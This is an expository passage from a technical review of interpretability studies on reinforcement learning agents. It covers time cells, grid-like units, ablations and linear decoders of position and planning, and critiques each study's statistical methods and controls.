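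With 200 features, every hundred units add 20,000 pairs to search, and the best match among so many will look better than it is. Still, a match this close is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear what the unit detects. Players can see flag status on the screen, so the unit may respond to part of the display rather than to anything the agent has worked out about its teammate. Editing the display while leaving the flag where it is would distinguish the two. Jaderberg and colleagues also don't report silencing the unit, so its effect on play is unknown.

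Other units responded to combinations of circumstances. When the researchers mapped the agent's recurrent states with t-SNE, the states clustered by the combination of flag status, room type and whether the agent was waiting to re-enter the game. The teammate unit responded to a single circumstance, but most of the structure in the agent's activity reflected combinations like these.

### Time cells without timekeeping

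Animals have no sense organ for time (*A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for interval timing exhibits similarities*, 2025), so neuroscientists have searched the brain for an internal clock. Two kinds of cell look promising. Time cells fire in sequence, each at a particular moment after an event, so that together they cover a delay. Ramping cells steadily increase or decrease their firing. In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) looked for both kinds in agents with 128 LSTM units.

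They trained 50 agents with different seeds on each of two main tasks. In the timing task, the agent saw two stimuli lasting between 10 and 40 steps and had to pick the longer. In the memory task, it saw a stimulus on the left or the right, waited 40 steps with no input, and then had to choose the other side. The memory task requires no timekeeping. After training, Lin and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes per agent and scored each unit with a measure that neuroscientists developed for cells tuned to place:

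$$I = \sum_t p(t)\,\lambda(t)\,\log_2\frac{\lambda(t)}{\bar\lambda}$$

where $\lambda(t)$ is the unit's average activation at time $t$, $\bar\lambda$ its overall average, and $p(t)$ the share of steps spent at that time. A flat curve scores zero, and a peak anywhere scores above zero, including a peak in the middle of the delay, which a correlation with time would miss. To count as a time cell, a unit had to beat 99% of 100 shuffled curves. It also needed similar curves on odd and even trials, again compared with shuffled data.

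Both kinds of cell appeared in both tasks, with more ramping cells in the timing task. In untrained networks, however, almost every unit qualified as a time cell, though none qualified as a ramping cell. So many units passed as time cells because the test compares each unit's average curve with a null distribution of shuffled curves, made by rotating the activations in every episode by a random amount before averaging. The rotation flattens any peak, so a unit passes if its activation changes in roughly the same way on every trial. These agents start each trial with their recurrent state reset to zero and get no input during the delay, so even random connections produce the same drift after the same stimulus. The test correctly detects that activation varies with time, but that is a much weaker claim than that the unit keeps time. Activity that repeats so reliably would be more surprising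 in a brain, because brains are noisy.

Lin and colleagues attributed the ramping cells' activity to value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 40 steps away is worth 0.67 of its full amount, and this fraction rises towards 1 as the delay runs out, so a unit that tracks value has to ramp. The researchers then gave the policy and the value estimate separate recurrent networks. The value network had many time cells and ramping cells, which responded almost identically whether the stimulus had been on the left or the right. The policy network had almost no ramping cells. Its units oscillated during the delay and mostly responded in opposite ways to the two stimuli. Many of these two-network agents failed to learn, so the comparison covers only the successful ones.

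This experiment shows one way that mixed selectivity can arise. In the original agents, a single recurrent layer had to supply a value estimate that depended on time and a choice that depended on the stimulus, and its units carried information about both time and the stimulus. The units' responses also depended on the task. When Lin and colleagues rewarded the left side regardless of the stimulus, the units' curves after left and right stimuli became nearly the same. When they let the agent move around a small arena during the delay, time-tuned units still appeared, but scrambling the agent's location was the only manipulation that significantly reduced the information the units carried about stimulus, time and place together. An agent that walks the same route on every trial is in the same place at the same time in each trial, so a unit that looks like a time cell may be closer to a place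 cell.

To find out whether time cells matter for performance, Lin and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units. Removing time cells hurt performance no more than removing ramping cells or units chosen at random. This is limited evidence against a special role for time cells, because 5,889 of the 6,400 units in the 50 agents carried significant information about stimulus and time in the timing task, so a random selection would have consisted largely of similar units. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers let the recurrent layer run normally and zeroed the chosen units only in the copy passed on to later layers. Performance then held up until many more units were zeroed, so most of the damage in the original experiment came from disrupting the layer's own activity over time. A decoder also read elapsed time from the population equally well on correct and incorrect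 trials, so the population's information about time had little to do with success.

### The Pong agent with three active units

In the memory task, a unit could have a striking tuning curve without being especially important. Norton's Pong agents are an example of the reverse. One of them, trained for 200 million frames on fixed random visual features, used only 3 of the 64 units in its first trainable layer and still scored close to the maximum of 21. Norton counted a unit as active if its average activation exceeded 0.01, and measured how well the three units separated the agent's effective actions (up, down and stay) and how strongly they correlated with value.

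| Unit | Fisher ratio for action | Correlation with value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Unit 54 has almost the same average activation whichever action the agent takes, yet when Norton removed it, the agent's score fell from +19.4 to +7.4. The layer feeds both the policy and value outputs. Norton explains the result by calling unit 54 a "value encoder" that mainly serves the value output, while units 42 and 47 mainly serve the policy.

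The 12-point fall in score after unit 54 was removed must have come through the policy output, because the value output doesn't determine which action the agent takes. Agents trained with PPO use the value output during learning, to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected. In Norton's ablation runs, the agent had stopped learning and took the action that the policy output ranked highest. If unit 54 had influenced only the value output, removing it would have left the score at +19.4.

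Unit 54 doesn't stand out in the correlations either, since unit 42 follows value just as closely. Norton adds that a small non-linear network can predict value from the three units with an $R^2$ of 0.993. A figure near 1 is expected, because the agent's own value output receives practically all its information through those same three units. The result confirms that the other 61 units contribute almost nothing, but it doesn't show what unit 54 does.

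A unit with no tuning to action can still be essential to choosing one. In an invented example, unit B takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 equally often, whichever way the paddle should move. Unit A equals B plus 1 when the right move is up, and B minus 1 when it is down. The policy moves up whenever A is greater than B, and is always right. A has a Fisher ratio of 0.4 and B has a ratio of exactly zero, so B looks irrelevant. But if B is fixed at zero, A is always greater, so the agent always moves up and is wrong half the time. If B also tracked the ball's distance, it would probably correlate with value, and an investigator might well label it a value unit.

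Measuring tuning to one variable at a time misses B because B's contribution depends on A. Looking only at moments when A equals 5 reveals it, since B is then 4 before every upward move and 6 before every downward one. An investigator could run the same check on Norton's agent by testing whether unit 54's activation differs between actions among frames in which units 42 and 47 have nearly the same activations. Because only three units are active, the investigator could also plot the chosen action for every combination of their activations, which would describe the policy almost completely.

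Two other things could explain part of the fall. The Fisher ratio weights all the sampled frames equally, but in Pong most of the paddle's movements make no difference, and a few just before the ball arrives decide the point. A unit that separated the actions only in those frames would have a low ratio overall. Fixing the unit at zero may also lower the score if the unit's activation normally stays far from zero and the next layer depends on that constant contribution. In both cases, fixing the unit at zero still affects the score by changing the policy.

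## Testing for place, direction and grid cells

Some of the best-known findings about single neurons concern position, and researchers have looked for the same tuning in networks that navigate. A place cell, in a rodent's hippocampus, fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way, wherever it is. A grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The same cortex contains border cells, which fire when the animal is beside a wall. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal track its position from its own movements (path integration) and work out a direct route to a remembered place.

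### Maps and scores

A rate map is a tuning curve for position. The investigator divides the arena into small squares, or bins, and averages a unit's activation over the steps the agent spent in each one. Neuroscientists summarise the map with a spatial information score:

$$I = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{r_i}{\bar r}\,\log_2\frac{r_i}{\bar r}$$

This is the score Lin and colleagues used for time cells, but with bins of space instead of moments in time, and divided by the unit's average activation. Here $p_i$ is the share of steps spent in bin $i$, $r_i$ is the unit's average activation there, and $\bar r$ is its overall average. If a unit is active in only one of four equally visited bins, its activation there is four times its overall average, so the score is ¼ × 4 × log₂4, or 2 bits.

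The formula assumes that activations behave like firing rates, which cannot be negative. Many units in agents have negative activations, including the outputs of an LSTM, which lie between −1 and 1. The logarithm is then undefined in some bins, and dividing by an average near zero produces very large ratios. Adding a constant to make every activation positive doesn't solve the problem, because the score depends on the constant. For example, a unit with activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0 in four bins scores 2 bits. Adding 1 to each activation lowers the score to 0.08 bits, although the unit distinguishes the bins equally well. For such units, the share of variance that position explains is a better measure, because adding a constant doesn't change it.

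An agent's behaviour can confound position with heading. Suppose an agent spends equal time in the two halves of a room but faces east on 90% of its steps in the left half and 10% in the right. A unit that is active only when the agent faces east will then have 0.53 bits of mutual information with position. Plotting a separate position map for each heading shows that the unit's activity doesn't vary with position when heading is fixed.

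For direction, the usual score is the resultant length. The investigator draws an arrow for each heading $\alpha_k$, as long as the unit's average activation $r_k$ at that heading, and adds the arrows together:

$$R = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\,(\cos\alpha_k,\ \sin\alpha_k)\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

The score is 1 for a unit active at a single heading and 0 for a unit active equally at two opposite headings, because the opposite arrows cancel. It therefore misses tuning that repeats around the circle. Negative activations cause the same problem for this score as for spatial information.

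Testing for a grid takes two steps. The investigator slides a copy of the rate map over the original and records their correlation at every shift, which gives a second map called the autocorrelogram. If the unit's fields form a triangular lattice, the autocorrelogram has six peaks around its centre, 60 degrees apart. The investigator then rotates the autocorrelogram and correlates it with the unrotated version. In the form that Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, use, the grid score is

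$$G = \min(\rho_{60},\rho_{120}) - \max(\rho_{30},\rho_{90},\rho_{150})$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the correlation after rotating by $\theta$ degrees. A triangular lattice matches itself at 60 and 120 degrees and scores high. A square lattice matches itself at 90 degrees and gets a negative score, however regular it is.

The grid score is built from correlations, so it works for units with negative activations. A map and its inverse also get the same score, so a unit that is least active at the points of a lattice scores as high as one that is most active there.

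### Grid-like units in a navigating agent

The best-known use of these tests is in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018). Before studying an agent, the researchers used supervised learning to train a network to estimate a simulated rat's position and heading from its speed and turning. The rat moved in a square arena 2.2 metres across. In the network, an LSTM of 128 units fed a linear layer of 512, which fed the outputs. The training targets at each step were the activities of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells, calculated from the rat's true position and heading. During training, the researchers also silenced a random half of the linear layer at each step, a technique called dropout.

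After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25%) counted as grid-like, 10% resembled head-direction cells, and 9% resembled border cells. The grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the previous one, within the range reported for rodents. Across 100 retrainings, an average of 23% of units were grid-like (standard deviation 2.8 points). No grid-like units appeared without dropout or another form of regularisation.

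A unit had to score above 0.37 to count as grid-like. *Supplemental Information for Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) explains that this threshold came from a null distribution, made by cutting each rate map into its separate fields and moving them to random places. The threshold was the 95th percentile, so about 26 of the 512 units would pass if their fields were scattered at random, far fewer than the 129 that did pass. The researchers also scored units from 500 untrained networks, which gave a lower threshold.

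They then built an agent around this network. The grid network kept learning from the supervised targets, but its inputs were now noisy velocity signals and occasional corrections from a vision module, which was also supervised. They used reinforcement learning to train a second LSTM, with 256 units, to choose actions and estimate value. This policy LSTM received visual features, the last reward and action, the current activity of the grid network's linear layer, and a goal code, which was a copy of that layer's activity stored when the agent last reached the goal. The grid-like units therefore came from supervised learning rather than from reward, which shaped how the agent used the spatial code.

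The agent had to find an unmarked goal in a square arena and return to it as often as possible, each time from a new random position. Each arrival earned 10 points, and the agent averaged 289 per episode. To test whether the agent used the goal code, which is the linear layer's activity at the goal, Banino and colleagues replaced it with the layer's activity at another place. The agent went straight to that place and circled it. An agent trained without the goal code did no better than a standard agent with no spatial input. These results are strong evidence that the agent steers by the code as a whole, but only about a fifth of the units in the code were grid-like.

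The researchers tried to isolate the effect of the grid-like units by silencing 64 of the 256 units in the agent's linear layer, in the goal code only. The average score was 126.1 when they silenced the 64 most grid-like units, 152.5 when they silenced 64 random units, and 151.7 when they silenced 64 units that had several firing fields but weren't grid-like. The last score makes it less likely that silencing just any units with several firing fields would lower the score as much.

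The difference of about 26 points equals 0.38 standard deviations. Banino and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42, but the formula in their supplement, applied to 100 episodes per condition, gives about 0.10 to 0.66. The wider interval still excludes zero, but the effect could be much smaller or larger than reported. Ablating 64 random units, which would have included about 14 grid-like ones, did no more damage than ablating a set that included none. All the ablated agents also scored far below 289, so losing a quarter of the code seems to matter more than which quarter is lost. That comparison is rough because the researchers trained the ablated agents with an incomplete goal code, which gave the agents a chance to adapt.

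The researchers then compared the agent with two others in harder mazes. The place agent received the true activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells instead of the grid network's code. A3C was the standard agent with no spatial input.

| Environment | Grid agent | Place agent | A3C agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 |
| Several rooms, doors that open and close | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 |
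| Larger version with doors | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 |
| Sunburst maze (shortcut test) | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, since episodes in the larger maze lasted more than twice as long. A professional human player scored 261 and 240.5 in the first two environments after ten practice episodes in each.

The sunburst maze has five parallel corridors between the start and the goal. At first, only the door furthest from the direct route was open. All five opened after the agent first reached the goal. The grid agent switched to the corridors that led most directly to the goal, but the other agents did not do this reliably. In a second maze, the shortest corridors stayed closed at both ends throughout training, so no agent could enter or see into them. The grid agent and the place agent performed about equally well on the longer routes. When the doors opened,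 only the grid agent took the shortcut through space it had never visited.

The shortcuts show that the grid agent had learned more than a set of familiar routes. The place agent received its true position and still failed to take them, so the grid agent's advantage cannot have come from knowing its position more accurately. It must have come from how the position was encoded, but the agents' entire codes differed, and the grid-like units were only one part of the grid agent's code. A closer comparison would use a grid network trained without dropout, which tracks position but has no grid-like units.

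### Why grid-like units appear

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported similar units in a simpler network. It had 100 recurrent units, whose activations could be negative, and received speed and direction as input. It was also trained with supervision, but to output the rat's horizontal and vertical coordinates rather than the activity of simulated place cells. Some units came to respond at points on a regular lattice, and others along borders or in parallel bands. The border responses appeared early in training and the lattices later, roughly the order in which border and grid cells mature in young rats.

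Cueva and Wei's networks tended to develop rectangular lattices when trained in a square arena, and lattices closer to triangular when trained in a hexagonal or triangular one. Real grid cells are usually triangular even in square boxes. A regular square lattice gets a negative grid score, so some of the units that Cueva and Wei called grid-like would fail the test that Banino and colleagues used. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats have lived in enclosures of various shapes, and that rats raised in one square box might develop square grids.

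Both studies needed extra constraints to get lattices. Cueva and Wei added noise to the units, set the speed input to zero much of the time, and penalised high activations. Without the penalty, grid-like units did not appear.

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, more systematically varied the training settings of a network like Banino and colleagues'. They tried high and low learning rates, which set how far each update moves the connection strengths, and strict and loose limits on gradient size. Only a low learning rate with a strict limit produced triangular lattices, while higher learning rates produced four-sided ones.

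Two of their other experiments bear on whether path integration produces the grid-like maps. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the arena, the network reached a very low error, but its maps had no apparent grid structure. A feedforward network that located itself from single images did develop grid-like maps, even though it had no memory and so couldn't integrate a path. Li and colleagues concluded that grids are a general and efficient code for space. But both networks that developed grids had learned to predict place-cell activity across the whole arena, so this training target may explain the grids just as well as the task does.

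Such a target could favour grids for a mathematical reason. The simulated place cells are bumps of equal width spread over the floor, and the similarity between any two depends only on the distance between them. Away from the walls, the most efficient components for building these bumps are waves that repeat across the arena. Three waves at angles of 60 degrees add up to a triangular lattice, and two at right angles add up to a square one. A network that has to produce all the bumps from a limited number of units is therefore under some pressure to develop repeating maps, and other settings help determine which lattice it gets.

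Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) based a wider criticism on this dependence. They argued that because grid units appear only with particular choices of training target and settings, the networks are weak evidence about why brains have grid cells. Much of their criticism concerned networks that Sorscher and colleagues trained on place-cell targets with a peak of activity surrounded by a dip. Targets of this shape favour waves of one length, which makes regular grids more likely. Sorscher and colleagues replied that the failures are expected, because their theory predicts which choices produce grids and which do not.

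Both sides therefore accept that learning to track position is not enough to produce grid units, and Li and colleagues' results support this. The two sides disagree about whether a brain would plausibly meet the extra conditions or whether researchers arrived at them because they produce grids. The answer depends on what place cells and their inputs are like in animals, so training more networks cannot settle it.

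### A network without place-cell targets

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units without using place-cell targets or coordinates. The network learned to predict its next sensory observation from the current one, partly hidden, and from signals about its own turning and speed. The observations varied smoothly over a square arena 2.2 metres across. Half the units received these inputs directly, and the rest received input only from other units. As in the brain, each unit's outgoing connections were either all excitatory or all inhibitory.

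A program that generates smooth random walks produced the network's movements, so the network chose no actions, and it received no reward. Its results are therefore evidence about whether spatial units need spatial targets, but they don't show whether reward can produce such units.

The network's activations cannot be negative, so Wang and colleagues could use the spatial information score. They kept active units that scored above 0.2 bits. A unit counted as place-like if it had one or two firing fields and the largest field contained at least 35% of the unit's total activity. A unit counted as grid-like if it had at least four fields and a grid score above 0.3. In their main network, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like.

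Across ten random seeds, the networks averaged 299.4 place-like units (standard deviation 4.9) and 30.0 grid-like units (standard deviation 19.2). The number of grid-like units therefore depended far more on the seed. The main network had nearly twice the average number of grid-like units, so judging by it alone would overestimate how many the method usually produces.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the variation partly reflects how sensitive the classification is. With a threshold of 0.1, 542 units counted as grid-like, including some whose lattices were distorted near the walls. They fixed their main threshold at 0.3, whereas Banino and colleagues derived a threshold of 0.37 from shuffled maps. That value can't be applied directly to Wang and colleagues' maps because the two studies' maps differ, but shuffling their maps in the same way would show how many of the 30 units to expect by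 chance.

Other evidence also suggests that the lattices are real. The average autocorrelogram of the grid-like units had six clear peaks, which requires the units to share a spacing and orientation. Selecting units by grid score would not by itself align them. When the researchers added walls that formed a winding path through the arena, the lattices broke up between corridors, as they do in rats.

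These grids also depended on the settings. When Wang and colleagues let each unit have both excitatory and inhibitory connections, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When they let each unit learn a constant offset to its input, none were grid-like, although place-like units still appeared. They also tested 1,000 combinations of noise level, amount of hidden input and speed of activity decay, using the looser threshold of 0.1. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units were more common with more noise and did not appear when too much of the input was hidden. The study shows that grids can appear without place-cell targets, but it doesn't show that they are a robust result of learning to predict.

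### Agents in a simulated water maze

The Morris water maze is a standard test of spatial memory in which a rodent must find a platform hidden under opaque water. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) built a simple two-dimensional version of the maze and trained agents in it with PPO. The agent saw the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching an invisible platform that was always in the same place near one corner. In the version they studied most, the only landmark was a small poster on the north wall. Each layer of the network had 16 units, and one layer was recurrent.

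Some agents learned from this reward alone. Others also had to answer a question at every step, such as which quarter of the maze they were in or which wall they were facing, and the simulator supplied the right answer during training. Liu and Borisyuk trained ten agents for each condition and mapped the activation of units in the first policy layer after the recurrent one. They measured sensitivity to position with their own score, which is high when areas of above-average and below-average activation are well separated, and sensitivity to direction with a version of the resultant length.

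Place-like and direction-like units appeared mainly in agents trained to answer supervised questions as well as to earn reward. The published maps with one clear preferred area come from agents that had learned to report their quarter of the maze or their distance from the platform. Units from agents trained by reward alone had some of the least coherent maps. One of these agents had a unit with a repeating spatial pattern, but the agent was circling the maze at the time and the pattern followed its path. All the supervised questions raised the average direction score above that of the reward-only agents, while extra rewards for exploring or for staying near the platform did not. The place and direction scores changed little after about the first third of training.

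Liu and Borisyuk also found that agents with higher scores took direct routes more often, and that the relation was stronger for direction than for position. They suggest that knowing its heading may be especially useful to an agent whose goal never moves. But the way they made the maps could produce some of this relation. Their formula for a unit's activation at a point $x_i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} z_j\, g(x_i, y_j)$$

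where $z_j$ is the activation at step $j$, $y_j$ the agent's position, $g$ a weight that shrinks with distance, and $N$ the total number of steps. To give an average, the sum should be divided by the total of the weights at that point. As printed, the formula divides by the same $N$ everywhere, so a unit whose activation never changes would appear most active wherever the agent spends most of its time.

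The direction maps use the same formula. An agent that heads straight for a platform in the south-east corner faces roughly south-east most of the time, so even a unit with constant activation would seem to prefer that direction. Direct routes could therefore raise the direction score without changing what the units represent. To check for this, an investigator could put a constant activation through the same analysis for each agent, or record all the agents along the same scripted paths.

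## Decoding variables from many units

Maps of single units can miss a variable that many units carry together. A decoder finds such a variable by combining the units' activations into one prediction. In the Capture the Flag agents of Jaderberg and colleagues, information about whether a teammate held the flag was present in the full recurrent state long before it appeared in any single unit.

### Fitting and testing a linear decoder

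The investigator saves the activations $h_t$ at each step, along with a label $y_t$, the true value of the variable at that step. For a continuous variable such as position, the usual choice is ridge regression, which finds the weights $A$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert y_t - A h_t - b\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert A\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, two units with nearly identical activations could receive huge weights of opposite sign, which would fit noise in the training data and predict poorly on new data. The investigator sets $\alpha$ by trying several values on episodes reserved for that purpose. A unit with small activations needs a large weight to affect the predictions much, and the penalty discourages large weights, so it helps to rescale all units to the same variance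 first.

For a yes-or-no variable, logistic regression predicts a probability,

$$P(y_t = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_t + b)}}$$

and chooses the weights that make the true labels most probable, usually with the same penalty. Plain accuracy can mislead when one answer is rare. If a teammate holds the flag on 5% of steps, a decoder that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Averaging its accuracy on the "yes" steps (0%) and the "no" steps (100%) gives 50%, which is chance.

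Investigators should test a decoder on whole episodes that were not used to fit it. If they pick test steps at random instead, nearly every one has a neighbour in the training data with almost the same activations and the same label, so even a decoder that has only memorised its training data will score well. Teaching code from Neuromatch, which runs online neuroscience courses, decodes an agent's position from its recurrent activity by fitting the decoder on the first 70% of trials and testing it on the rest.

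### What the baselines rule out

Suppose a decoder predicts a foraging agent's distance from its starting point and explains 70% of the variance on held-out episodes. To interpret that figure, the investigator needs to know how much variance simpler predictors explain on the same episodes.

A decoder fitted to the raw observation tests whether the variable was already available in the input. If it does as well as the decoder fitted to the agent's units, the agent didn't have to compute or remember anything to have that information. For a recurrent agent, the investigator should also fit a decoder to the last few observations and actions, since a short history may be enough.

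Decoding from an untrained network with the same layers shows how much of the result comes from the architecture, since random recurrent connections also preserve traces of recent inputs. The untrained network has to receive the trained agent's observations, because if it selected its own actions, it would go to different places and the two decoders would have different data.

To test the decoding procedure, the investigator pairs each episode's activations with another episode's labels, as in the cross-episode null for single units, and refits the decoder. The score on held-out episodes should be near zero. A clearly positive score means that test data leaked into the fitting or that the variable changes in a similar way in every episode.

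Elapsed time can produce such a course. If every episode starts at the centre of the arena and the agent spends its first few hundred steps moving outwards, the step number alone predicts the distance from the start. A decoder given only the step number shows how much of the 70% elapsed time could account for. This is a realistic worry, because the recurrent state of Reveron-Fonseca's ball-finding agents served mostly as a clock.

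When the decoded variable is the agent's position at another time, the natural baseline is to guess that the agent stays where it is. The error of that guess is the agent's average displacement over the interval. The guess is very good over two or three steps, so decoding a position two steps ahead is weak evidence that the units represent more than the current position.

The investigator can also combine the baselines. If the step number and the last ten observations together explain 60% of the variance, and adding the activations raises this to 70%, the activations explain 10 percentage points that the baselines do not.

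### Foraging behaviour in ForageWorld

ForageWorld, the foraging task of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, is a modified version of Craftax, a survival game on a grid. Each episode begins at the centre of a new 96-by-96 arena containing obstacles, lakes and patches of cows. Each patch empties as the agent eats, then slowly refills. The agent also has to drink, sleep and escape predators, and the episode ends when its health reaches zero or after 100,000 steps. The agents trained with PPO for 3 billion steps. Their recurrent layer has 512 gated recurrent units, which are simpler relatives of the LSTM cell.

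The researchers first examined the agent's behaviour. Early in an episode, the agent made loops out from the centre and back, covering a new direction each time. Later it mostly walked straight between patches it had found. The agent was not rewarded for exploring, so this sequence shows what the demands of survival can produce.

To find out how the agents chose which patch to revisit, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents, using each agent's history at a patch to predict whether it chose that patch. The time since the last visit and the number of cows seen at the patch had large coefficients, about −0.6 and 0.53 respectively. The other five coefficients were below 0.1 in magnitude. For example, agents slightly avoided patches where they had met more predators and slightly preferred patches where their estimates of position had been less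 accurate.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agent tracks such variables over hundreds or thousands of steps and uses them to choose where to go. The regression does not establish this, because it did not include the distance to each patch. Recently visited patches are usually nearby, so the agent may choose them because they are close. An agent could also return to a patch with many cows because it happened to pass close enough to see them. The regression also left most of the choices unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.12 on a measure that can reach 0.75 when agents choose half of the patches.

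### Decoding past and future positions

The researchers then fitted a separate ridge decoder for each interval into the past or future. The decoders predicted position relative to the centre of the arena above chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but their accuracy for position relative to the agent itself stayed at chance. Accuracy rose over training and was moderately higher in networks with 90% of their connections pruned.

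Training each decoder on the first 75% of an episode and testing it on the rest avoids the problem with randomly chosen steps, since only steps near the boundary have close neighbours in the other set. But the last quarter takes place in the same arena, among patches and lakes the agent has already visited. A decoder could learn to associate a pattern of activity with a particular lake, and be right when the agent returns there.

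Simmons-Edler and colleagues varied the number of arenas to check that the decoder wasn't relying on local cues. Using many arenas makes decoding harder because one set of weights has to fit them all. They also say that a single decoder that works across many arenas generalises across episodes. However, if the first part of every test episode was in the training data, the decoder never faced an unfamiliar arena. A simple way to check whether it generalises would be to fit it on some episodes and test it on others.

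The decoder's weights also need careful interpretation. The researchers compared the weights for past and future positions and found that decoding the two relied on overlapping units, with less overlap at longer intervals. But a large weight doesn't show that a unit carries the variable. Suppose one unit's activation is position plus an unrelated signal, and a second unit carries only that signal. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so both get large weights, although the second contains no information about position.

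### An added loss for position

Besides the usual PPO objective, the decoded agents had been trained to estimate their position relative to the centre at every step, using an extra output for the estimate and an extra loss that penalised errors in it. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this loss, position decoding accuracy fell to chance. *ForageWorld*, an earlier conference abstract by Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025), also reports that agents trained to track their position represented past and future locations more clearly than agents that were not.

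Supervised training therefore made the agent's current position decodable, just as it produced the grid-like units of Banino and colleagues. It also explains, at least in part, the contrast between the two coordinate systems, because the loss was defined on position relative to the centre. The researchers also chose the strength of the loss partly by how well the agent encoded position.

Agents trained without the loss moved in much the same way as those trained with it, although they performed somewhat worse. They still needed memory, since agents with no recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died early. The recurrent agents trained without the loss may have stored position in a form that a linear decoder can't read, or they may have used another kind of memory, such as a tendency to retrace recent moves. Either way, they could produce most of the foraging behaviour without the position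 code that the decoder found in the other agents.

This makes it hard to accept Simmons-Edler and colleagues' claim, in the abstract of the published paper, that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics". The looping exploration did emerge without a specific incentive, but the decoding evidence came from agents with a specific incentive to encode position. In their own account from April 2026, they describe the extra loss as the one change they made for this task and say it induces complex, animal-like behaviour. They still make the planning claim, and they state it more strongly. The paper reported accuracy above chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, whereas the later account reports "high accuracy" at least that far ahead.

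### Prediction without a plan

The loss rewarded the agent only for representing its current position, so decoding its future position might still reveal a plan. The researchers used average displacement as the chance level. If this is the average distance travelled over the interval, the decoder did better than guessing that the agent would stay where it was, and the activations must contain some information about where it would go next.

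That information need not be a plan. The agents often returned to the centre, and the arena has walls, so an agent far to the east will probably be less far east later on. Take one coordinate, measured from the centre, with variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between its values now and at the later time. The mean squared errors of guessing the current value $x$ and of guessing $\rho x$, a point nearer the centre, are

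$$E_{\text{stay}} = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad E_{\text{shrink}} = \sigma^2(1-\rho^2), \qquad \frac{E_{\text{shrink}}}{E_{\text{stay}}} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the second guess has a 25% smaller squared error, although it uses only the agent's current position. Ridge regression will find this guess automatically. A decoder could reduce the error further by using the direction of the last few moves, because an agent walking north tends to continue north for a while.

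A plan to walk 30 squares east is information about displacement, so the chance-level result for position relative to the agent would count against a plan if the decoded target was displacement. But a decoder that beats the stay-put guess must use some information about displacement, so the two results are consistent only if the target was something else, such as a distance without a direction. A clearer test would decode displacement along the grid's axes and compare the result with a prediction from the current position, recent moves and visible surroundings.

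Even if the activations did better than all of these, the agent might not be planning. An agent that always walked the same circuit could choose one move at a time, and its position 100 steps ahead would still be perfectly predictable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that behaviour alone can't easily distinguish an agent that plans its route to food from one that decides from moment to moment. Predicting the route from activations doesn't distinguish them either, because both agents' future moves depend on their current state.

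A more telling comparison uses situations where the agent's position, recent moves and view are the same but it later goes to different patches. If the activations differ between those cases well before the paths diverge, the agent may be holding a destination in memory. Changing the activations to indicate another destination would then test whether the agent acts on that destination. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports this kind of test with plans decoded from a Sokoban agent.

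### Maps decoded from blind agents

Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, decoded spatial information from agents whose training had no mapping loss. The blind agents sensed only their own movement and learned by reinforcement learning to reach a given point in simulated houses. They were rewarded for navigating to the goal, and reached it about 95% of the time in unfamiliar houses, partly by following walls.

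The researchers trained a second network to turn the agent's recurrent state at the end of an episode into a floor plan showing where the agent could walk. This network learned from true floor plans, but only after the agent's own training was complete, so the floor plans could not have shaped the agent's memory. Position labels did shape the agent's memory in ForageWorld, so the blind agents are much better evidence that learning to navigate can lead an agent to store spatial information.

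Decoded maps need different controls, however. An agent can work out much of its route from information about its own movement, and everywhere it has been must be open floor. A decoder could therefore draw a fairly good floor plan by tracing that route and widening it a little. Wijmans and colleagues found that maps decoded from trained agents' memory were better than those decoded from untrained agents' memory. Training had improved what the memory retained, but part of that improvement could be a better record of the route. Accuracy in places the agent had never visited would be stronger evidence of a map.

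Two other results suggest that the agents' memory was more selective than a record of the route. It retained less about exploratory detours than about the rest of the path. The researchers also gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which they trained to make the same trip. The second agent took more direct routes than it did without that memory, so the memory contained information that an agent could use to navigate. But the second agent learned to use the memory through its own training, so the first may never have used it in the same way.

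### Decoders that do the work themselves

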